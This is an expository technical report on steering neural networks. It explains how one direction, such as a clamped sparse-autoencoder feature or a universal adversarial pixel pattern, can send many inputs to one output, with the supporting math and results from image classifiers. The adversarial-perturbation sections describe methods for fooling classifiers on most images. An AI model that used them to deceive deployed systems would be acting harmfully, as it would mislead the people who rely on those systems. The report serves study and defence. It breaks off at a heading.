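# Attractor features in steered neural networks: how one direction can drive many inputs to one output, and how to detect it

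## What it means for one direction to send many inputs to one output

A neural network converts an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into lists of numbers and computes its prediction from them. An attractor feature is one fixed change to those numbers that brings very different inputs to the same prediction. This matters to people who control networks by changing these numbers, because a change they intend as an adjustment may erase the input's influence on the prediction. It also matters to people who study attacks, because an attacker can reuse one change that works on every input instead of computing a new one each time.

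Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. CLIP is a model that matches images with written descriptions. They held one of its internal features, which they call "dragon", at a fixed value while the model processed a set of images. As they raised the value, the model assigned less probability to words for what the images showed and more to the word "dragon", one of 5,000 entries in the vocabulary. The shift was complete at a value of 150, and larger values had no additional effect.

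### Representations, readouts and steering

CLIP's image model cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then rewrite these vectors in sequence. An input's vector at a given layer is called its representation, or activation, at that layer. We can think of it as a point in a space with 768 axes. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space.

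The last step, the readout, is linear. For each possible output c the network has a weight vector w_c and usually a constant b_c, and it computes a score from the final representation h:

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

This score is the logit of c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the output with the largest logit is the prediction. An ordinary image classifier learns one weight vector per class. In CLIP, the weight vectors come from a companion text model that converts each word of a chosen vocabulary into a vector, so the vocabulary determines the possible outputs. A language model computes one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) and recomputes them at each position in the text.

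Steering means changing the representation while the network runs. In the simplest version one adds a multiple of a direction u to the representation and lets the remaining layers carry on as usual:

h → h + αu

The number α is the steering strength, which *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), a paper on language models, calls the steering coefficient. A value of α is hard to interpret by itself because representations in one network can be many times longer than in another. Joseph and colleagues warn that their value of 150 may not carry over to other models. The strength is easier to interpret as a fraction of the representation's usual length.

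The dragon direction came out of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite representations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The need for one arises because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the construction for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. An encoder assigns each dictionary direction d_j a coefficient f_j(x), which is zero or positive, and a decoder adds the directions back together:

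x ≈ b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

Training minimises this reconstruction's error plus a penalty on the coefficients, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million directions, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on any one token. Training does not specify what the directions stand for. People name them afterwards by looking at the inputs on which each coefficient is large.

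To steer with such a feature, one overwrites its coefficient with a fixed value s, which Templeton and colleagues call clamping. When they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Clamping changes the reconstruction by (s − f_j(x)) d_j. When the concept is absent from the input, as it is in most inputs, f_j(x) is near zero, so clamping has nearly the same effect as adding the fixed vector s d_j.

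### A definition in three conditions

A direction counts as an attractor feature only if steering along it drives diverse inputs to the same output, at a much lower strength than random directions need.

The test inputs should be diverse, because a push that changes the prediction for every wolf photograph to "husky" may only have moved a group of similar inputs across a decision boundary they were all near. A fair test set covers many of the network's original predictions and includes few inputs for which the network already predicts the destination output.

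Whether two outputs count as the same depends on how finely we group them. Joseph and colleagues contrast the dragon feature with two others. Their "tree" feature leads to tree concepts, and their "apache" feature spreads probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue". The apache feature has a common output if we group words by topic, but not if we count each word separately. Researchers should choose the grouping before the experiment, because otherwise they could count almost any result as a common output.

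A large enough push along almost any direction sends all inputs to a single output. For a push just before the readout, this follows from simple algebra. A collapse at high strength is therefore no evidence that the direction is special. The main test is to compare it with random directions, applied at the same layer and strength, and to record for each one the share of inputs that produce its most frequent output. Counting only how often the random directions lead to "dragon" could miss collapses onto other outputs.

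An early experiment on images showed that a specially computed direction can change far more predictions than random directions of the same length. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single pattern of pixel changes and added it to every image in a test set. The pattern had a length of 2,000, about 4% of the average image's length of about 50,000. It changed the prediction of CaffeNet, an image classifier, for 85% of the images, while random patterns of the same length changed 10%. They estimated that a random pattern would need a length of around 20,000 to change the prediction for most images. These figures measure only how often predictions changed, not whether they changed to the same label.

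The dragon feature is a good candidate because the images end in one output. But Joseph and colleagues compared their features with single neurons, not with random directions at the same strength, so they did not test whether the dragon feature meets the third condition.

### Fooling rate and dominance ratio

The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose prediction changes under the push, whether or not the new predictions agree. The dominance ratio is the share of all predictions after the push that fall in the k most frequent labels, written D_k in *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022). D_1 is the share of the single most common label.

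Suppose that ten inputs start with ten different predictions and that one tries two pushes on them.

| Before | After push A | After push B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | dragon | lynx |
| truck | dragon | van |
| tulip | dragon | poppy |
| violin | dragon | cello |
| bridge | dragon | pier |
| pizza | dragon | pie |
| owl | dragon | hawk |
| shoe | dragon | boot |
| piano | dragon | organ |
| teapot | teapot | teapot |

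Both pushes change nine of the ten predictions, so both have a fooling rate of 90%. But only push A, with a D_1 of 90%, behaves like an attractor feature. Push B moves inputs to neighbouring labels and leaves them as scattered as before, so its D_1 is 10%, the lowest possible with ten inputs.

High dominance guarantees a high fooling rate if the winning label was rare before the push. Every input that now has the winning label c either had it before or changed to it, so if p_c is the share that had it before, the fooling rate is at least D_1 − p_c. There is no such guarantee if the label was already common. For example, if seven of the ten inputs are labeled "dragon" at the start, a push of zero strength gives a D_1 of 70% and a fooling rate of zero. An experimenter should therefore report the winning label's share both before and after the push.

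The gap between the two measures also appears in trained networks. Ye and colleagues computed one universal pattern for each of several image classifiers with 1,000 classes, where a typical class starts with about 0.1% of the predictions:

| Network | Fooling rate | D_1 | D_5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98.45% | 93.32% | 95.95% |
| ResNet50 | 96.23% | 51.24% | 91.64% |
| AlexNet | 97.77% | 35.18% | 60.64% |

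The three networks have almost the same fooling rate, but in VGG16 nearly all the images go to one label, in ResNet50 a handful of labels share them, and in AlexNet almost 40% end outside the top five labels. Even a "low" dominance of 35% is about 350 times the starting share of a typical class. It seems better to treat the second condition as a matter of degree and report D_1 and D_5 together than to set a percentage threshold.

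In some experiments, the attacker chooses a target class beforehand. The targeted fooling ratio then measures the share of inputs that end up in that class. A high ratio shows that some push sends many inputs to the class, but not that the network favours it, because the attacker searched specifically for a push that would have this effect.

### One effect, several names

"Attractor feature" has no agreed definition, and most of the relevant work does not use the phrase. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe universal perturbations and the "dominant labels" they lead to. Ye and colleagues call the concentration on a few labels "label dominance". *Dominant Patterns* (2021) has its own term for image-sized patterns that change most predictions and can be found without labelled data. Joseph and colleagues call a feature "steerable" if fixing its value shifts the output probabilities enough,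 and "perfectly" steerable if all the probability goes to one concept. These terms overlap but are not equivalent. A universal perturbation need not send inputs to the same output, as push B shows, and a feature can count as steerable without having been tested against random directions.

The word "attractor" often means something else. In *DiRGeo* (2026), a common attractor is a single point in representation space, which serves as a simple rival explanation for the directions in which representations move. *Identity as Attractor* (2026) uses the word for a target region of a language model's activation space. In an exploratory test, steering toward the region worked best at a moderate strength. The paper attributes this to stronger steering overshooting the region, but the test used only five prompts, too few to settle the matter. This sense of "attractor" still differs from the one used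 here, because a region can be overshot, whereas the dragon feature kept producing "dragon" however far its value rose above 150.

### How this differs from attractors in dynamical systems

Both papers borrow from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points as the same rule updates it repeatedly. For example, the rule "halve the number and add one" turns 10 into 6, then 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, and turns −6 into −2, then 0, 1, 1.5 and so on. Both sequences approach 2, and each step halves the distance between them. If something disturbs the number, later steps move it back toward 2.

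Adding αu to two representations leaves the difference between them unchanged at that layer, since (h_1 + αu) − (h_2 + αu) = h_1 − h_2. The two inputs can still produce the same output because both representations have moved into the region where the same logit is largest. They don't stay there without the push, and running a classifier again without it restores the original predictions. By contrast, *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) describes a stable attractor as self-correcting, so that only a sufficient push can move the state into the territory of a different one. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) treats internally generated activity as the mark of an attractor system and recommends testing for it with as little outside input as possible, whereas a steering vector is entirely outside input.

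*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a true attractor in recent work on language models. It reports that prompts on one subject, such as "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and a question about Mount Doom, have nearly the same representation at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, although they share hardly any words. Chytas and Singh hypothesize that the layers together act as a contraction, a map that shrinks distances, with a separate attractor for each concept. They model this by fitting one contracting map per concept and applying it repeatedly. This is an approximation, because the real layers all have different weights, and related prompts could also converge in a network that does not repeat any map. The convergence happens without steering and only among inputs that already share a subject, whereas an attractor feature must bring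 together diverse inputs. Chytas and Singh also average the representations for a concept and use the result as a steering vector. Adding the average for another programming language at layer 19 made the model translate code into that language. Each output was still a translation of its own input, so the vector did not send many inputs to one output.

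## Why any direction, pushed far enough, ends in one output

A strong push can drive all inputs to one output. This is easiest to explain when the push is applied just before the readout, where the logits are linear functions of the representation. Explaining it for earlier layers takes other arguments, and there are more exceptions.

### The linear case

Take a network with logits z_k(h) = w_k · h + b_k. Adding αv to the representation gives

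z_k(h + αv) = z_k(h) + α(w_k · v)

Each logit changes at a constant rate of w_k · v per unit of strength, whatever the input. Let y be the output whose logit has the highest rate. For some inputs, y's logit may start far below the others, but that starting gap is fixed, and y's logit gains on every other logit as α grows. So every input eventually produces y. The exception is a tie for the highest rate, which a randomly drawn direction will practically never produce unless two outputs share the same weight vector.

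We can also calculate how hard the push must be. Output y overtakes output k once its gain, α(w_y · v − w_k · v), exceeds k's head start, z_k(h) − z_y(h). It has to overtake all of its rivals, so y captures the input h when

α > the largest value, over all k other than y, of (z_k(h) − z_y(h)) / (w_y · v − w_k · v)

The numerator depends on the input, and the denominator depends only on the direction. If the threshold is negative, the network predicts y without a push.

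For example, three classes could have no biases and weight vectors w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0, 1) and w_3 = (−1, −1). The inputs (3, 1), (−2, −3) and (1, 4) start in classes 1, 3 and 2. The table lists their predicted classes, in that order, as we push them along each of two directions of length one.

| Strength α | Along (0.6, 0.8) | Along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 2 |
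| 4.5 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 11 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |

Steering along (0.6, 0.8) or (0, 1) eventually puts every input in class 2, but the strength required differs. Along (0.6, 0.8), the three logits change at rates of 0.6, 0.8 and −1.4, so the class 2 logit rises only 0.2 per unit of strength relative to class 1. For the input (3, 1), it starts 2 points below the class 1 logit and needs a strength of 10 to equal it. The other two inputs need less, so the full collapse comes just above α = 10. Along (0, 1), the rates are 0, 1 and −1. The input that needs the most strength is now (−2, −3), where the class 2 logit starts 8 points below class 3 and the gap closes at 2 points per unit, so the collapse comes just above α = 4. The input representations have an average length of about 3.6, so the two thresholds are roughly 2.8 and 1.1 times that length.

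At a strength of 4.5, the first direction has moved (−2, −3) into class 1, but pushing further moves it to a different class. The most common label at a moderate strength can therefore differ from the final one. Along the diagonal (1, 1), classes 1 and 2 tie because they gain at the same rate, so (3, 1) stays in class 1 and (1, 4) stays in class 2 however hard we push.

In a space with many axes, most random directions are spread across the axes, like (0.6, 0.8), rather than aligned with one, like (0, 1). If a weight vector has length L, a random direction in d dimensions typically changes its logit at a rate of about L/√d. A direction aligned with the weight vector changes it at the full rate L, which is about 28 times faster in CLIP's 768 dimensions. One output still wins along a random direction, but its lead grows slowly, so the collapse to that output takes a larger push.

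### Deep networks without normalisation

Many image classifiers consist of linear layers separated by ReLUs, functions that replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network is piecewise affine, which means its input space splits into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and inside each region the logits are linear functions of the input plus constants.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a straight line outward from the origin eventually enters one region and never leaves it, so the linear case applies from then on. If no two classes have identical weights within a region, the probability of one class tends to 1 along almost every direction. They can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition.

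Their theorem covers lines from the origin, whereas steering starts from a different point for each input. The result extends to these starting points because the network has finitely many regions, so its logits have a maximum slope. Moving the starting point from the origin to x therefore changes each logit by at most a fixed multiple of the length of x. The largest logit's lead over the others grows in proportion to α, so for large enough α it exceeds any change due to the starting point, and the same class has the largest logit for every input.

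The theorem assumes that the input can be pushed without limit, so Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. It also does not hold for every architecture. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training examples. Far from the data, all the logits approach zero and all K classes approach the same probability, 1/K. A very strong push therefore still erases the influence of the input, but it does not produce a confident prediction.

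### What layer normalisation changes

CLIP's image model and most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream, for each position in the text or each patch of the image. Every layer reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its own result to the original. The common variant called RMSNorm rescales a vector of d numbers to a standard length:

LN(h) = √d · h / |h|

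LN then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. After this step, only the direction of h matters. When α is large, h + αv points almost exactly along v regardless of h, so LN(h + αv) approaches LN(v).

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, extend this to the whole network. The layers after the push read only normalised vectors, so the total they add to the stream, R(α), stays below a fixed bound while αv keeps growing. With W as the matrix of readout weights, the logits become

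z(α) = W · LN(h + αv + R(α)) → W · LN(v)

The limit on the right contains nothing from the input.

Suppose two representations of equal length are at right angles to each other and to v, and we push both along v by r times that length. The cosine of the angle between them becomes r²/(1 + r²), which is 0 without a push, 0.5 at r = 1, 0.9 at r = 3 and 0.99 at r = 10. The push leaves the distance between them unchanged but makes both vectors longer. Normalisation then scales that distance down with them, so when r is large the next layer receives two nearly identical vectors.

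In the linear case, the top output's logit lead keeps growing as the push gets stronger, so its probability approaches 1. With normalisation, the logits approach finite values, so the limiting probabilities may be spread over many tokens. The most likely token is then the same for every prompt, barring ties, but sampling can still produce different words.

How large α must be depends on the length of the residual stream vector. In every language model tested in *Angular Steering* (2025), this length grows exponentially with depth, at rates that differ even within one model family. The same α can therefore be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead adds α|h|v, where v has length one, so α = 0.5 always adds a vector half as long as the current representation. The growth also affects which output the network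 gives. A push that dwarfs the stream at an early layer may be modest compared with what later layers add. Those layers read nearly the same normalised vector whatever the prompt, so they add nearly the same thing each time. The network can then give one output for all prompts, but that output need not be the one with the largest w_k · v.

At moderate strengths, normalisation can also weaken a steering vector's effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of steering vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning, found that a vector inserted at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B helped less than one at layer 25. Inserting the vector after layer 25's input normalisation removed most of the difference.

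### When the limit does not apply

The proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues assumes a non-zero push at every position in the text. If we steer only an earlier token, the residual stream at the last position, from which the model predicts the next token, has no αv term. The last token keeps its own content, and the steered token can influence it only through attention, the operation that passes information between positions. The model normalises the steered token before applying attention, so the token's influence stays bounded however large α becomes. The prediction may change, but it need not be the same for all prompts.

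Steering only the last token is enough to determine the next prediction when α is large, because αv then dominates at the position the model predicts from. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tested this and saw the same overall pattern as when they steered every position. But if steering stops after the prompt, the limit applies only to the first new token, because αv isn't added at later positions.

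Some directions have no effect. Standard LayerNorm, unlike RMSNorm, first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates. If v has the same number in every coordinate, this subtraction removes αv completely, so every later layer computes the same result as it would without the push.

### Small pushes depend on the input

At low strength the outcome depends on how the network responds near each input. The first-order approximation is

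z(h + αv) ≈ z(h) + αJ(h)v

The Jacobian J(h) is the matrix of slopes that describes how fast each logit changes as each coordinate of h changes. For a push just before the readout, J(h) is the weight matrix W, which is the same for all inputs. At earlier layers it varies, so one direction can raise the logit of "dragon" for one image and lower it for another. A direction v has a common effect across inputs only if J(h)v points roughly the same way for all of them. If J(h)v were exactly equal everywhere, the push would change any given logit by the same amount for every input, which is equivalent to changing the model's prior over answers. The Jacobian's singular vectors can also be used to search for influential directions.

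Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured how well these effects agree. He added single SAE features to the last token's representation at α = 1, recorded how all the logits changed in each context, and computed the cosine between each change and the feature's average change. Identical effects would give a value of 1. On fresh contexts, groups of 25 to 32 features had these averages:

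| Model | Mean absolute cosine with the average effect |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80–0.88 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.54–0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21–0.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17–0.21 |

In the two larger models, the effect of a feature depended heavily on the context. These values may overstate the agreement, because the absolute value counts an opposite effect as a consistent one. The table does not show that agreement falls with model size, because α = 1 is a different relative strength in each model and the models came with different kinds of SAE. These pushes are also weak. Features with inconsistent effects at α = 1 must still converge on one output if the push at the last position becomes large enough.

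The approximation may hold only over a short range. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually changed the representation after the first layer from one prompt's to another's. The output hardly changed for most of the way, then switched abruptly. These stable regions were absent in untrained models, and their boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. Within a stable region the slopes are close to zero, so the Jacobian there contains little information about what happens at the boundary. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's resistance to small pushes also depends on their direction.

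Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) give a similar account of steering in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They find that natural representations lie in separate basins, that later layers counteract small disturbances within a basin, and that steering moves representations from one basin to another. The model was much more likely to switch to the target language when they adjusted the steering strength to move each representation into the other basin than when they used a fixed strength.

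*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports contrary evidence from GPT-2. The model's output was especially sensitive to feature directions, and slopes predicted the change in output well at the strengths that matter in practice. The two sets of results are compatible if the slopes are flat along most directions and steep along a few. But good linear predictions in GPT-2 are weak evidence about much larger models, where the boundaries between regions are sharper.

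A single vector therefore takes effect at different strengths for different prompts. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the strength at which a target concept first appeared in the output of Gemma-2B-IT. They also computed a difference vector for each prompt by subtracting its ordinary representation from its representation when it asks for the concept. Prompts with similar difference vectors did not respond at similar strengths (correlation −0.034). Gao and colleagues attribute this to overlapping concepts whose mixture varies from prompt to prompt. But the capture threshold would vary somewhat even in a linear network, because it depends on the logits each input starts with.

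### How probabilities rise and fall along the way

As a push grows from weak to strong enough to cause collapse, an output can become more likely and then less likely again. In the worked example, pushing from (−2, −3) along (0.6, 0.8) raises the probability of class 1 from 0.09% to a peak of about 49% near α = 4.7. It then falls to 27% at α = 10 and 5% at α = 20. Class 1 first gains probability from class 3 and then loses it to class 2.

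Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern is general in a simplified language model. Their assumptions are strong:

- The vocabulary splits into equally large concepts that share no tokens, and each context contains tokens of only one concept.
- A token z has probability a_z after contexts of its own concept and a lower probability b_z, still above zero, after all others.
- The model has one freely adjustable vector per context and a linear readout, with no layers or normalisation, and it has learned these probabilities perfectly.

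The steering vector is a difference of means. One takes a set of "positive" contexts that belong to the target concept and an equally large set of "negative" contexts that do not, and subtracts the average representation of the second set from that of the first. For each token z, let M(z) be the average of log p(z | c) over the positive contexts minus its average over the negative ones. Since the readout is linear, M(z) is the rate at which steering raises the token's logit, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. The steered probability is then

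p_α(z | c) = p(z | c) · exp(αM(z)) / S

where S is the sum of the same expression over all tokens. This is the linear case again, with M(z) in the role of w_k · v. Differentiating it gives

dp_α(z | c)/dα = p_α(z | c) · (M(z) − m(α))

Here m(α) is the average of M over the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability at α. As α grows, probability shifts toward tokens with a higher M, so m(α) keeps rising. A token gains probability while its M is above m(α) and loses probability once m(α) has passed it.

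This explains the first theorem. Nearly every token's probability peaks at a single steering strength. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which keep getting more likely as strength increases, and those with the lowest M, which keep getting less likely. Under the assumptions, tokens of the target concept have a positive M and all other tokens have an M of zero or less, so every off-target token peaks at a lower strength than every target token. Positive steering at first makes an off-target token more likely only if its M exceeds the average at α = 0. Otherwise the token peaks at zero or negative strength, and positive steering only makes it less likely.

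In the limit, all the probability goes to the tokens with the highest M, so the probability of most words in the target concept also falls to zero. By the second theorem, the combined probability of all the target concept's words still rises at every step. For any other concept that contains no token with an extreme M, the combined probability tends to zero. The paper's text describes this limit as the "unsteered value", but the formula and the proof both give zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the curve for the target concept as S-shaped because they can write it as tanh of another function. This is possible for any probability curve, so the firmer result is that the curve never falls.

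The third theorem concerns cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. Near α = 0, it grows in proportion to α² and to the variance of M. A perfectly trained model has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so a small push in either direction raises it slightly, and pushing further raises it at an increasing rate.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, with twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. They typically built each steering vector from average representations of 500 texts that showed the concept and 500 that did not. They then tracked the eight most likely tokens at α = 200. Most of these peaked and declined, while a few kept rising. Steering toward "evil" at middle or late layers produced leading tokens such as "horrifying", "destruction" and "terror".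 At early layers, fewer of the leading tokens were related to the concept. Because the tokens were chosen for being likely at α = 200, the sample favours those that rise and is less representative of the rest of the vocabulary.

The evidence for the second theorem is weaker. The researchers used another language model to judge whether the steered texts expressed the concept, and they describe the predicted curve as "more often true than false". Some texts degenerated into punctuation. In one case the curve for "evil" rose, dipped and rose again, partly because the judge counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction removed most of the early rise.

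Cross-entropy behaved as predicted at strengths near zero and levelled off at high strengths. The normalisation limit predicts this levelling off, because the model's predictions cannot get any worse once they stop depending on the prompt. The simplified model cannot explain it, because without normalisation the cross-entropy would keep growing with α.

### Why collapse is weak evidence

These steering vectors all came from examples of a concept, but the normalisation limit does not depend on that. Any vector that normalisation does not remove leads to a fixed set of probabilities when scaled up far enough, and so does almost any direction under a linear readout. The winning label is informative about what the direction represents, because it shows which readout weights the direction matches best. But a random direction would also have a best match, perhaps a comma or an unrelated word.

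The plateau in the dragon feature's effect also isn't evidence that the feature is special. Normalisation would produce a plateau for most directions if the push reaches the position that the model's output is computed from.

The comparison with matched random directions therefore has to use strengths at which most of them still let different inputs produce different outputs. In the worked example, the two directions could be distinguished at α = 4.5 but not at α = 11. For practical steering, Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly suggest searching only below the strength at which the output stops depending on the prompt or narrows to a few tokens.

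## Universal image perturbations and the labels they favour

Experiments on image classifiers provide the oldest evidence that one direction can drive many different inputs to the same output at a strength where random directions do not. In these experiments, the direction is a fixed pattern v of small pixel changes, added to the image itself. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for patterns that make a classifier wrong as often as possible, and found as a by-product that many of the altered images received the same labels.

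### Building one perturbation for all images

Their algorithm needs a classifier, a set of sample images, a size limit and a target fooling rate. It starts with v = 0 and takes the images one at a time:

1. Add the current v to the image. If this already changes the prediction, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that carries the image, with v already added, across a decision boundary.
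3. Add this extra change to v.
4. If v is now over the size limit, replace it with the nearest pattern within the limit.

The algorithm repeats full passes through the sample until v fools enough of the images. Finding the smallest change in step 2 exactly is hard, so the researchers used DeepFool, which treats the boundaries near an image as flat, steps toward the closest one and repeats until the label changes. In step 4, if the limit applies to the length of v, the algorithm shrinks the whole pattern by one factor. If the limit applies to each pixel value, the algorithm cuts back only the values that exceed the limit.

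Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried both kinds: a maximum length of 2,000, and a maximum change of 10 to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. People can barely see either change. The images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers built each pattern from 10,000 images, about ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 others:

| Network | Fooling rate, length up to 2,000 | Fooling rate, pixel change up to 10 |
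|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The fooling rates were at most 2.4 percentage points higher on the sample images than on new images, so the patterns did not depend on quirks of the sample. A pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. A network can also have more than one such direction. Shuffling the sample produced five patterns for GoogLeNet that looked alike but had pairwise cosine similarities of at most 0.1.

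The patterns also work on networks other than the one they were built for. With the pixel limit, the pattern built for VGG-19 fooled the other five networks on 54% to 74% of images. The weakest pairing was GoogLeNet's pattern on VGG-16, at 39%. Training VGG-F further on perturbed images gave limited protection. A newly computed pattern still fooled it on 76% of images, and after a second round of training the figure was 80%.

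These averages can hide large differences between classes. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports a pattern with an average fooling rate of 46% on VGG-16. The pattern fooled fewer than 20% of the images in 77 classes and more than 80% in 37 others. A test for attractor features should therefore check that the effect doesn't come from a few vulnerable classes.

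### Where the wrong labels go

The perturbed images' wrong labels were concentrated on several classes, even though DeepFool moves towards the closest boundary regardless of class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of GoogLeNet's labels, with an arrow from label i to label j if most images of class i were relabelled j. The graph split into separate groups, and in each group most arrows pointed to a single label, which they called the dominant label.

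The strength of this effect varies greatly with the method. *Dominant Patterns* compares five methods on VGG-19, all with the pixel limit of 10. GAP trains a second network to generate a perturbation, and NAG trains one to generate a range of them. TUAP comes from *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020).

| Method | Fooling rate | Most frequent label | Five most frequent labels |
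|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 77.8% | 15.67% | 35.01% |
| GAP | 80.1% | 8.09% | 25.99% |
| NAG | 83.78% | 1.59% | 5.85% |
| TUAP | 94.98% | 87.30% | 88.94% |
| *Dominant Patterns* | 97.45% | 92.93% | 95.51% |

With the original algorithm, the most frequent label has about 150 times the share of a typical class, but almost two thirds of the images receive labels outside the five most frequent. NAG fools more images than the original algorithm but hardly concentrates them on particular labels. A perturbation can evidently fool most images without favouring any label much, so the concentration needs a separate explanation.

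*Dominant Patterns* searches for dominance directly, which helps explain its 93%. It adjusts v until the logits for an image plus v point in nearly the same direction as the logits for v alone. The result shows how strong dominance can be when a method optimizes for it, but it doesn't show how often dominance arises without that optimization.

FG-UAP, the method of Ye and colleagues, is better evidence on that point because it is not optimized to produce a common label. It adjusts v to minimize the cosine between an image's representations with and without v, taken just before the readout. Across nine networks, the most frequent label still accounted for 35% to 93% of the perturbed images, even though the objective allowed different images to move in different directions. In all nine, that label was also the network's prediction for the perturbation alone.

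In a linear network, adding a strong enough v would likewise give every image v's own label, because v would contribute more to the logits than the image does. Real classifiers are not linear, but Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) found in *Data-Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-Box Attack* that the average logits of perturbed images were roughly proportional to the logits of the perturbation alone.

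The pattern's influence grows through the network's layers. *Dominant Patterns* ran 10,000 images through VGG-19 and compared each layer's output for the perturbed image with its outputs for the clean image and for the pattern alone. In early layers the perturbed image's output resembled the clean image's, and by the last convolutional layer it resembled the pattern's. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) found that perturbations with a chosen target class sharply lowered the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, at successive layers. This suggests that the network settles on a class earlier than usual.

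If the images share a representation before the readout, replacing the readout should not separate them. *Dominant Patterns* tested this by freezing VGG-19's convolutional layers and retraining the layers after them to sort CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, into ten classes. With the old pattern added, the retrained network classified 99.99% of the pictures as "frog".

### Comparison with random patterns

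The published comparison with random patterns reports how many predictions changed, not which labels they changed to, but this still limits the share of images that any one label could gain. Random patterns of length 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's predictions, so a label that starts with 0.1% of the images could end with at most about 10%, even if every changed prediction went to it.

All nine of FG-UAP's D_1 values are far above this ceiling. The comparison isn't exact, because the 10% comes from one network and from shorter patterns: changing all 150,528 values of a typical input by 10 gives a pattern with a length of about 3,900. But random patterns needed a length of around 20,000 to change most predictions, so the extra length is unlikely to account for a D_1 of 80% or 90%. The original algorithm's 16% on VGG-19 is too close to the ceiling to distinguish it from the effect of random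 patterns without directly counting the labels they produce.

### Is the dominant label simply the largest?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesised that the dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from most images, but they did not test this. One could test it by pushing images in random directions until their labels change and checking whether the new labels are the same dominant ones.

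Later results make it doubtful that region size is the whole explanation. If it were, the dominant label should depend mainly on the network, but in *Dominant Patterns* the label for VGG-16 changed with the images used to build the pattern. It was "sock" for ImageNet photographs, "church" for another photo collection, and "brain coral" for artificial images. VGG-19 was more stable, with "common iguana" for both photo collections, but FG-UAP's pattern led it to classify images as "brain coral".

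Ye and colleagues also used a targeted version of FG-UAP to send images to ten arbitrary classes of VGG-16. It sent between 73% and 84% of images to the chosen class, somewhat less than the 94% for brain coral, the class that the untargeted search had found. Many classes therefore seem to have a direction that can send most images to them, and an untargeted search seems to find one of the easiest. This complicates the search for backdoors, which are triggers that someone plants during training, because a class can have such a direction without any tampering.

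The effect also occurs in audio. In *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) added fixed sound patterns to recordings of spoken commands. Their small network sorted the recordings into twelve classes, including "left", "up", "stop" and "unknown". They call one class an attractor for another if the perturbation moves at least a third of the second class's inputs into the first. This report uses the word similarly, but for directions instead of classes.

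Vadillo and colleagues computed ten perturbations with a version of the original algorithm. In nine, "left" or "unknown" received the largest share of the errors. They then barred the algorithm from moving toward "left", and "unknown" led in nine of ten new perturbations. When they barred both "left" and "unknown", "up" led in seven, "right" in two and "go" in one. "Up" had led in only one of the unrestricted runs. One class received most of the errors every time, so dominance in this network does not depend on one exceptional class.

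### Boundaries that face the same way

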